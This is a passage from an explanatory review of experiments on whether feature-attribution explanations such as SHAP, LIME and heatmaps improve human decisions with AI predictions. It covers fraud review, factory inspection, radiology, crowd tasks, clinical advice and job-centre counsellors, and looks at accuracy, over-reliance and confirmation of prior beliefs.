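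The two experiments differ mainly in the score's effect on accuracy. In the 2021 experiment, the score seemed to make decisions less accurate, and the explanations seemed to undo some of that harm. Under more realistic conditions, the score made decisions more accurate, so there was no harm for explanations to undo. A company that had read only the 2021 paper might have bought explanations to solve a problem that came from the experiment's artificial sample.

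### Eight versions of SHAP

Both experiments used a single version of SHAP, so a different version might have helped. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported a comparison of eight versions, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when calculating the model's output without it. In the earlier example, this choice determined whether a man's gender got an attribution of 0 or −10.

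The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and risk in pregnancy, so this is only partly a study of fraud review. Each participant saw some cases with an explanation and some without. The score apparently stayed on the screen either way, although the paper doesn't say so outright.

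The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is no explanation, and for clarity it is the average explanation.

| Version | What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in the permitted range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
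| Marginal | Values from other cases, kept together as they occurred | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from other cases, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from cases that resemble this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases that would get a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

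Suppose reviewers get 80 of 100 cases right without an explanation, or odds of 4 to 1. The highest accuracy ratio, 1.19, would raise that to about 83 cases, and the lowest, 0.76, would lower it to about 75. Four of the eight ratios are above 1 and four are below, but none is reliably different from 1.

That is good evidence against a large benefit from SHAP in general, but weaker evidence about any single version. Given its standard error, the joint-marginal version could lead to anywhere from about 77 to 87 correct decisions in this example, a difference that would matter a great deal to a bank. Participants also found this version the clearest, so it would be sensible to test it again with more people.

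The usual technical tests, which evaluate explanations without involving users, also do not help to choose a version. One such test checks whether removing the top-ranked features changes the model's output as expected. The filtered conditional version ranked first on several of these tests, but participants found it confusing, and its accuracy ratio was 0.79. Across all the versions, better technical results were not associated with greater clarity or confidence.

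### What higher confidence shows

The conditional, counterfactual and mean baseline versions clearly made people more confident, but accuracy did not rise with confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, and conclude that explanations encourage over-reliance.

Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy doesn't establish that attributions increase over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. With only the model's score, reviewers in each of two offices accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. Adding an attribution chart makes reviewers in both offices more confident. In the first office, it changes no decisions. In the second, reviewers now accept 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones, so they still make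 80 correct decisions but over-rely on the model more.

The paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong advice, or whether their confidence rose mainly when they were right or when they were wrong. But the researchers recorded the model's prediction, the person's decision and their stated confidence for every review and have released their measurements, so someone else could work out both.

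They found that reviewers were less likely to be right the further the model's score was from the truth, and that this mattered far more than which explanation reviewers saw. This fits with people following the model, but a case that misleads the model may also be hard for a person. The finding also doesn't show that explanations made people follow the score more closely.

All three experiments involved Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, who work there, co-wrote all three papers, and the first two experiments used the same three analysts, so the results should not be counted as three independent findings. Commercial bias towards a negative result seems unlikely, because Feedzai offers explanations to its customers and has little reason to want them to fail. The shared design is a more realistic concern, since all three experiments showed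 a short list of contributions next to a score and none tested a very different display.

### Students and crowd workers

But the negative result does not depend on Feedzai. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had already tested SHAP on 159 people, mostly students. The participants had to say which of a model's alerts (cases it had flagged) were mistakes. They always saw the model's confidence score, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

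In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at ten people whom the model had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year. They judged each person from five facts and the score, then judged again after seeing the SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time at first and 61% afterwards. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. However, the students may have been reluctant to change answers they had just given.

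The second experiment avoided that problem. Its 57 participants judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results from 13 facts, and saw the SHAP values from the start for half the cases and not at all for the rest. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a right answer or more than doubled them. The first experiment therefore provides most of the evidence.

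SHAP changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 with it. For another, 5 of 20 without SHAP mentioned a previous failure, compared with 11 of 25 with it. Weerts and colleagues found shifts like these in five cases by searching the answers for the words whose use had changed most, so one or two may be due to chance. We would expect new reasons and unchanged accuracy if people used SHAP to justify decisions they had already made. But the participants may also have sincerely considered the absences and found them unhelpful.

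In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people working without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further, and explanations did not significantly affect how well people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of a person's accuracy.

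The results are a little better when people have to choose between models, as Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers did. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a similar test on 796 crowd workers, with the control group that the earlier test lacked. The workers saw bar charts from two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, and both predicted New York prices. The control group saw bars of random length, which the researchers call a placebo explanation.

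Workers with SHAP charts picked the better model 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% with the placebo. The advantage was about nine points when the data included extra features, most of them yes-or-no categories, and three points without them.

On the data with extra categories, workers in the placebo group, who saw meaningless bars, chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers chose the model with the smaller error displayed on the screen, which would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. The SHAP group chose correctly 69.5% of the time on the same data, almost 20 points better than chance, but the placebo group made more than half of that gain without SHAP. The remaining nine points support using attributions to find bad models, but not to judge individual applicants.

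### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The best evidence that attributions help people decide comes from image tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with people doing tasks from their own jobs. In both, everyone saw the same AI score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap, so any difference between the groups is due to the heatmap.

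The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Forty-eight workers each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. All the workers could compare each picture with one of a faultless board. The heatmap coloured the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

In the second study, conducted online in early 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Here the heatmap showed which regions had most affected the AI's score.

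The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items people catch and the share of sound items they approve. Someone who approved every item would score 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
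| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant in both experiments, and people with heatmaps were no slower. Finding 93% of defects instead of 82% is a large improvement for a factory.

With the heatmap, the radiologists found no more lesions but raised fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, up from about 68%. They also followed the AI more often when it was right, but overruled it less often when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues say in their discussion that heatmaps helped people both to follow good predictions and to reject bad ones, but only the factory results support the claim about rejecting bad ones.

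Even there, the evidence about wrong predictions is limited. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. On average, workers with a heatmap overruled 4.8 of the five wrong predictions, and workers without one overruled 4.3. Different mistakes could have given a different result. The finding that people followed correct predictions more often is based on far more images.

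On the circuit boards, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did much worse than if they had always followed it, while workers with the heatmap did slightly better than the AI alone. So most of the gain came from people no longer overruling a very good model. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and telling them might have achieved some of the same improvement more simply. The radiologists' results were similar relative to the AI's 82.2%, although their heatmap group beat the AI by a somewhat larger margin.

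The researchers repeated the factory task with crowd workers with no inspection experience. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for factory workers. The researchers had expected experts to benefit because experts can compare an explanation with what they know. If novices benefit nearly as much, specialist knowledge can't be the main reason. It seems more likely that the heatmaps showed people where to look, and that anyone could then see whether a part was missing.

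An often-cited success in medicine is harder to interpret. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the trial provided compelling evidence that the system could improve these judgements, but it compared anaesthetists who had both predictions and SHAP explanations with anaesthetists who had neither. The predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement, and the 2024 results from fraud analysts show that this is a real possibility.

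### Pooled results

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* and found no effect on performance from adding explanations to AI predictions. Rogha (2023) noted in *Explain To Decide* that researchers had studied how explanations affect the joint performance of people and AI less than they had studied the models and explanation methods.

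The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues is older than the heatmap results and two of the three fraud-review papers. It also averages over very different tasks, so an overall effect near zero could combine a gain like the factory workers' with no gain or a loss on several other tasks.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 4,589 participants. Haag did the analysis because some studies still reported improvements while others reported negligible or negative effects. It compares decisions made with explained AI against unaided decisions. This comparison helps an organisation decide whether to introduce a system at all but, as with the anaesthetists, it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

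### Where the gains occurred

The main difference between the factory and the fraud desk is that a factory worker can check whether a heatmap points to a real defect. If the colour falls on an empty socket where the reference picture has a component, he can see in a few seconds that the board is defective. If SHAP gives a lot of weight to a new shipping address, the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but not that the payment is fraudulent, because plenty of honest customers move house.

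The heatmap also reduced how much people had to search. A low score means that something may be wrong somewhere on the board, and the heatmap narrows that down to one spot. A fraud analyst already has the payment's details on the screen, and the attribution adds only how much each detail counted in the model. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts' main suggestions included using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details stood out. That would make an attribution work more like the factory heatmap.

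A third difference is how much people could gain by following the model. Factory workers were overruling a model that was right about 195 boards in 200. Fraud analysts see only the payments that the model could not clearly classify, so an explanation that persuaded them to agree with it more often would not make many more of their decisions correct.

Cinà and colleagues expected attributions to be more useful for tables than for images, but the accuracy results so far favor images. Understanding a factor seems to matter less than being able to tell from it whether the model's answer is right. But this comparison is between separate studies, which also differed in their participants, their models and how often the AI was wrong. A proper test would vary how easily people can check the explanation while keeping the task the same.

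The loan officer's position is mostly like the fraud analyst's. He can read in the file that the applicant has defaulted, but he can't learn from it whether she will repay this loan. His attribution chart is most likely to improve a decision when it leads him to check a record that turns out to be wrong, such as another person's default listed in her file.

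## Whether attributions lead people to accept wrong advice

Over-reliance can increase substantially while the accuracy of people's decisions stays the same. Suppose a model predicts, yes or no, whether each of 100 loan applicants will default, and is right about 80 of them. When the loan officer sees only the predictions, he accepts 70 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. When he also sees attributions, he accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no prediction gives the right answer, so he is correct about 80 applicants in both cases (70 + 10 without attributions, 76 + 4 with them).

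| | Prediction only | Prediction and attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

If the model is right in a share *A* of cases, and the officer accepts a share *r* of its right predictions and a share *w* of its wrong ones, his accuracy is

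$$A\,r + (1-A)(1-w)$$

With *A* at 0.8, a rise of 7.5 percentage points in *r* cancels out a rise of 30 points in *w*. As the model gets more accurate, a larger rise in over-reliance can go undetected in an accuracy figure. If the model is right 95% of the time, a rise of one point in *r* cancels out a rise of 19 points in *w*.

The bank could get 80 decisions right by following the model without an officer. It employs the officer largely to catch the model's 20 errors, and he catches ten of them without the attribution but only four with it. To detect this drop, an experiment has to measure how often people follow right advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice.

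### Beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would improve their results. In the study of anaesthetists, for example, the model alone scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The anaesthetists scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the model's help, which was still worse than the model.

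The researchers, who included Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, each of whom judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, which were short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

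On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But Bansal and colleagues also looked separately at right and wrong AI answers. As in the 100-case example, people with an explanation did better on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

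Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw the highlighted words did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have started ignoring the AI after a few obvious mistakes. Those who judged book reviews were the most likely to report ignoring it.

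This experiment gives mixed evidence on whether attributions cause over-reliance, although many later papers cite it as evidence that explanations do. Only the review tasks used attributions, and over-reliance rose on one and fell on the other. The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set, so a different eight might have given a different result.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

People can also follow bad advice because they don't notice that a case is strange. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for the same apartment, but some also saw how the model calculated it, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square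 foot.

These figures are coefficients, not attributions, but the two are closely related. In a linear model, the standard SHAP value for bathrooms is $350,000 times the difference between this apartment's number of bathrooms and the average number.

The study included a made-up one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of how few bedrooms there were. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw only the prediction. The second experiment found the same with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. The effect was modest, as the reported statistics imply a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. On ordinary apartments, people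 who saw the workings of a simple model followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complicated one.

The visible calculation seems to have distracted people more than it persuaded them. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the calculation again did worse than people who saw only the prediction, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

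In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Afterwards, those who saw the model's calculation corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that pricing the apartment without the model made people look at its rooms. But some of the improvement may have come from a change to the screen where people made their final estimate. In the first two experiments, it showed their guess at what the model would predict, and in the third it showed their own first price instead.

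A loan officer could be distracted in the same way. While comparing the attribution bars for the default and income, he may miss that, according to the file, the applicant defaulted at age nine.

### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that is systematically wrong. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

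The clinicians first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six with AI, three using an ordinary model and three using one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw image explanations.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
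| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model made people's decisions much worse, and the explanations corrected little or none of that harm. Explanations had a small advantage with the biased model, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore shows that explanations failed to prevent over-reliance in a case where they should have been useful, but it does not show that they increase it.

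The clinicians had a fair chance of seeing the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students in the husky experiment noticed a similar flaw, but they had training in machine learning and the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked. The clinicians were diagnosing patients. Someone studying the lungs may see a coloured patch over bone as a minor oddity, and the colour doesn't explain why bone should matter.

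More recent evidence on reading brain scans is less alarming but also less informative. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant, and the overall figures could hide opposite changes in accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

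### Features and examples

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied why people accept wrong advice by asking 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI. Half used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

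Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI's predictions. For eight of them, the explanation was a LIME chart or LIME highlighting. For the other eight, the explanation was two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was wrong on three cases in each set of eight, far more often than usual, so that the researchers could see how people dealt with its mistakes.

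On incomes, people were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with features and 71.1% with examples. On biographies, the figures were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. Participants had answered alone first, so the results show what happened when they and the AI disagreed.

| | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right income answer when the AI was wrong | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 |
| Kept a right profession when the AI was wrong | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
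| Corrected a wrong income answer when the AI was right | 12 of 17 | 12 of 18 |
| Corrected a wrong profession when the AI was right | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |

Across the whole income task, people accepted 32 of 39 wrong predictions when they saw feature-based explanations. Working alone, they had got 25 of those cases wrong, so the AI's help added seven mistakes. With example-based explanations, mistakes on wrong predictions rose only from 21 to 24.

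The think-aloud recordings suggest several reasons for the difference. Highlighting distracted people from the case itself. One participant complained that it made them "think less", and another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. People also admitted more often to having only a weak hunch when they saw features. In five of the eight cases where someone abandoned a right answer about income, they admitted to a weak hunch and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after considering only part of it. With biographies, people in four of ten such cases followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation.

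Judging advice from a feature chart also takes knowledge that people may not have. The chart shows how much weight the model gave to age, for example, but the user has to know how much weight age deserves. Many participants could say that age mattered but not whether its bar was too long. Participants found it easier to compare two similar people, and they sometimes learned from the comparison. One worked out from the examples that a biography mentioning prestigious art venues probably belonged to a professor, and so rejected the AI's answer of "teacher".

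The examples also showed participants when the AI was unreliable. If it had been wrong about both similar cases, they usually distrusted it on the current one. A feature chart can in principle give a similar warning, because bars of about equal total length in both directions suggest a close call, but participants hardly ever noticed this.

The examples and charts differed in more than format, however. The examples included true answers, while the charts contained nothing about whether the model was right. A loan officer who learns that the model wrongly predicted default for two very similar applicants has new evidence, which would help him in any format. Still, simply copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on biographies.

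Chen and colleagues did not test predictions alone, so the extra mistakes participants made with feature explanations may have come from the predictions. The sample was also small, and most participants had experience with machine learning.

A larger experiment a year later included that comparison, and its results suggest the opposite. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, assigned 274 people to see AI advice with features, examples, both or no explanation. No style improved reliance of any kind compared with advice alone. People who saw examples, with or without features, accepted wrong advice more often, even though these styles seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

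Thinking aloud may account for some of the conflict. Participants in the 2023 study found examples less intuitive than features, and Casolin and colleagues doubt whether people would put the same effort into examples if they didn't have to talk through their reasoning. The earlier comparisons they review had mixed results. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice about images, while feature contributions had no significant effect. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often clinicians accepted recommendations with either type of explanation. Evidence from 26 people is too little to justify replacing attribution charts with examples yet, but their reasons for deferring to the AI are still useful because they apply to feature charts whatever the alternative is.

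### Acceptance without a right answer

Studies of doctors often measure how far an explanation moves them towards the AI's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations made decisions on written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. Each doctor saw three versions of the advice, in varying order: the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, and the prediction with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

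The researchers measured acceptance by "weight of advice", which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used in their third experiment:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six, and she then orders five. She has moved three of the four units toward the recommendation, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

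Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. The averages by seniority were:

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between the three versions were significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. In surgical departments, SHAP hardly changed the average, which was 0.50 compared with 0.48 for the result alone.

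We cannot tell from these figures whether people were right to accept the advice. The surgeon who moved from two units to five has a weight of advice of 0.75 whether the patient needs six units or two. In the first case she ends up close to the right order, and in the second the advice has led her to order three units too many. Nor can we tell whether she moved because she learned something from the clinical text or because it gave her a sentence she could put in the notes.

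Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability all rose and fell with acceptance, but they don't show whether doctors are accepting wrong advice, because a doctor can be satisfied with advice that is wrong. Ratings may not even reflect how much an explanation influences a doctor. Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

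*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's diagnosis was correct, so it did not test whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. Accepting the diagnosis was always the right choice, and an explanation that made people accept any advice would have looked very effective. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice is a different matter and recommend testing it.

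### When explanations make people more sceptical

Explanations do sometimes help people reject wrong advice, as heatmaps seemed to do for the factory inspectors. Casolin and colleagues also describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand, and that people use explanations more when they are paid more for accuracy. Over-reliance therefore depends partly on whether checking is worth the effort.

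There is also evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance without leading people to accept more wrong advice. In an experiment that Casolin and colleagues summarise, Schemmer and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice. Feature-based explanations led people to correct a wrong first answer more often when the AI was right, and made no significant difference to how often they kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues, who did a similar analysis of four of their own earlier studies, found that explanations led people to abandon more right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

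An explanation can also lead people to reject a right answer they had reached on their own, even though the AI agrees with it. In the think-aloud study, this happened six times with feature explanations and never with examples, usually because something in the explanation looked wrong, such as the exact weight of one feature. A model can give a feature a strange weight and still reach the right answer, so an officer who rejects every prediction with an odd-looking weight will make new mistakes.

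Some of the participants observed by Chen and colleagues, mainly those with machine learning experience, discounted predictions when the chart gave a lot of weight to gender, a protected attribute. They did the same when the AI made different predictions for similar people of different genders. They were worried about biases that models can learn, which is a sound concern. But men's and women's incomes do differ on average, so using gender may make a model's income predictions more accurate. A person may have good legal or moral reasons to reject such a prediction, but an experiment that scores only accuracy would count rejecting a correct one as under-reliance.

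The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A model can treat women differently without using gender, for instance by relying on occupation or gaps in employment. The chart would then list "occupation", which looks reasonable to consider, and a loan officer who watches for "gender" would accept the prediction.

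## Whether people read attributions to fit what they already think

Before deciding on a loan, an officer may give extra weight to the bars in an attribution chart that fit his beliefs about borrowers and overlook the rest. This selective reading can change his decision, unlike rationalisation, which comes after it. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the loan file alone, so they need other evidence.

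### Signs of rationalisation

One sign that people read attributions to fit what they already think is that they keep their first judgement even when the explanation contains a good reason to change it. An unchanged judgement proves little by itself, because a correct one ought to survive. Suppose the largest bar on the chart is a default, and the file shows that it belongs to someone else. If officers who had already written "refuse" stick to it as often as they do when the default is genuine, the chart is not informing their decisions.

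Rationalisation should also affect which reasons people cite. Suppose that, with the score alone, 50% of the officers who wrote "refuse" mention the default in their reasons, compared with 20% of those who wrote "approve". With the chart, 80% of the refusers mention it, but still only 20% of the approvers. Both groups saw the same bar, but it increased mentions of the default only among the officers whose decision it supported.

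Another sign is that people become more confident when the chart agrees with them, but not more accurate. For example, officers might be right 70% of the time whether or not the chart matches their view, but feel 85% sure when it does and 65% sure when it doesn't. All these comparisons need a condition in which people see only the model's prediction, because a prediction that agrees with them can make them more confident even without a chart.

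### Job counsellors in six centres

Between October 2019 and June 2020, researchers tested SHAP at six job centres of a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must judge whether each person who registers as unemployed has a low, medium or high risk of being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers trained a model on past cases to make the same prediction from 95 features, 89 of them about the person and six about the job centre.

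All the counsellors saw the model's risk score and its rating. In three centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by their SHAP values. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres formed a prediction-only condition. Each counsellor then kept the model's rating or replaced it, and stated her confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody told the counsellors later whether they had been right.

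The SHAP list was often one-sided. For a high rating, it showed the six features that raised the person's risk the most, and for a low rating, the six that lowered it the most. A medium rating came with three of each. A counsellor who thought a high rating was too high therefore saw no features in the person's favour and had to find them in the record herself.

In the first paper on the experiment, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that explanations slightly raised confidence in the final decision and had a negligible effect on its quality. That resembles the third sign of rationalisation, but this average result does not show when confidence rose. Two later papers on the same experiment investigated the timing.

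### Confidence and shared features

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, expected counsellors to feel more confident when SHAP named features they already considered important. To find those features, they fitted a statistical model to predict counsellors' final ratings and kept only the strongest predictors. Seven remained, including age, a welfare payment called the social integration subsidy, and whether the person's last contract had expired. For each case, they then counted how many of the seven were among the six features SHAP showed. For centres without SHAP, they used the six features the counsellor would have seen with it.

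Their regression implies these average levels of confidence:

| | No shared features | Four or more shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Score and SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference with SHAP | −0.25 | +0.03 |

Nearly all of the headline result, the 0.284-point gap between the two differences, reflects a loss of confidence rather than a gain from seeing one's own beliefs confirmed. Counsellors became less sure when SHAP named none of the features they usually relied on, and hardly any surer when it named four or more. The result also depends heavily on the cases with no shared features. When the comparison group includes cases with one shared feature, the gap falls to 0.078, and with up to two it falls to 0.028.

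Unequal confidence could still cause unfair decisions. Wan and colleagues imagine an employer choosing between two job candidates with equally good predictions. The explanation for one lists a PhD, and the explanation for the other lists an online certificate. An employer who already values PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and may hire that person.

A second analysis in the 2022 paper found a larger gain in confidence among counsellors who had raised the model's rating. Counsellors tended to do this for people who, for example, were not EU citizens or whose schooling had ended at ninth grade. When at least two such features were among the six features, counsellors with SHAP were about 0.18 points more confident in the higher rating than counsellors without it. When none were, they were about 0.09 points less confident.

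This looks more like people using an attribution to back their own view against the model, but the researchers counted features regardless of whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. When the model rated someone as low-risk, every feature on the list was there because it lowered the predicted risk. A counsellor who raised that rating, and felt surer because citizenship was listed, would have misread evidence against her view as support for it. If the rating was medium, citizenship might have been listed because it raised the predicted risk, and she would have read it correctly.

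Another problem is that the researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs, the seven features, from ratings that counsellors gave after seeing the model's rating. If counsellors usually kept the model's rating, the features that predict their ratings will mostly be the features that drive the model. The researchers' later paper lists the nine features that best summarise the model's predictions, and five of the seven are among them. "Shared features" may therefore partly measure how typical a case was for the model. If so, counsellors were less sure about unusual cases. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their list describes the judgement of the algorithm and the human together, and assume that it is close to the human's alone.

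### Graduates with a high-risk rating

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, in which the explanation contradicts a belief. They identified the belief from how counsellors in the centres without SHAP changed the model's ratings, which is better evidence of disagreement than the final ratings alone. College education stood out because it raised the model's estimate of risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

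The researchers then compared decisions on 5,728 high-risk predictions with what had happened to those people by December 2021. They counted a decision as right if the counsellor kept the high rating for someone who became long-term unemployed, or lowered it for someone who did not. When college education was not on the list, the share of right decisions was 3.5 percentage points lower for counsellors with SHAP than for those without it. When college education was on the list, the gap was 10.4 points wider (standard error 3.0), or about 14 points in total.

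The paper's other regressions separate counsellors who kept the high rating from those who changed it. Adding up their coefficients gives the following differences between counsellors with and without SHAP:

| | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when keeping the rating | −2 points | −7 points |
| Accuracy when changing the rating | +2 points | −19 points |
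| Confidence when keeping the rating | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Confidence when changing the rating | +0.10 | −0.06 |

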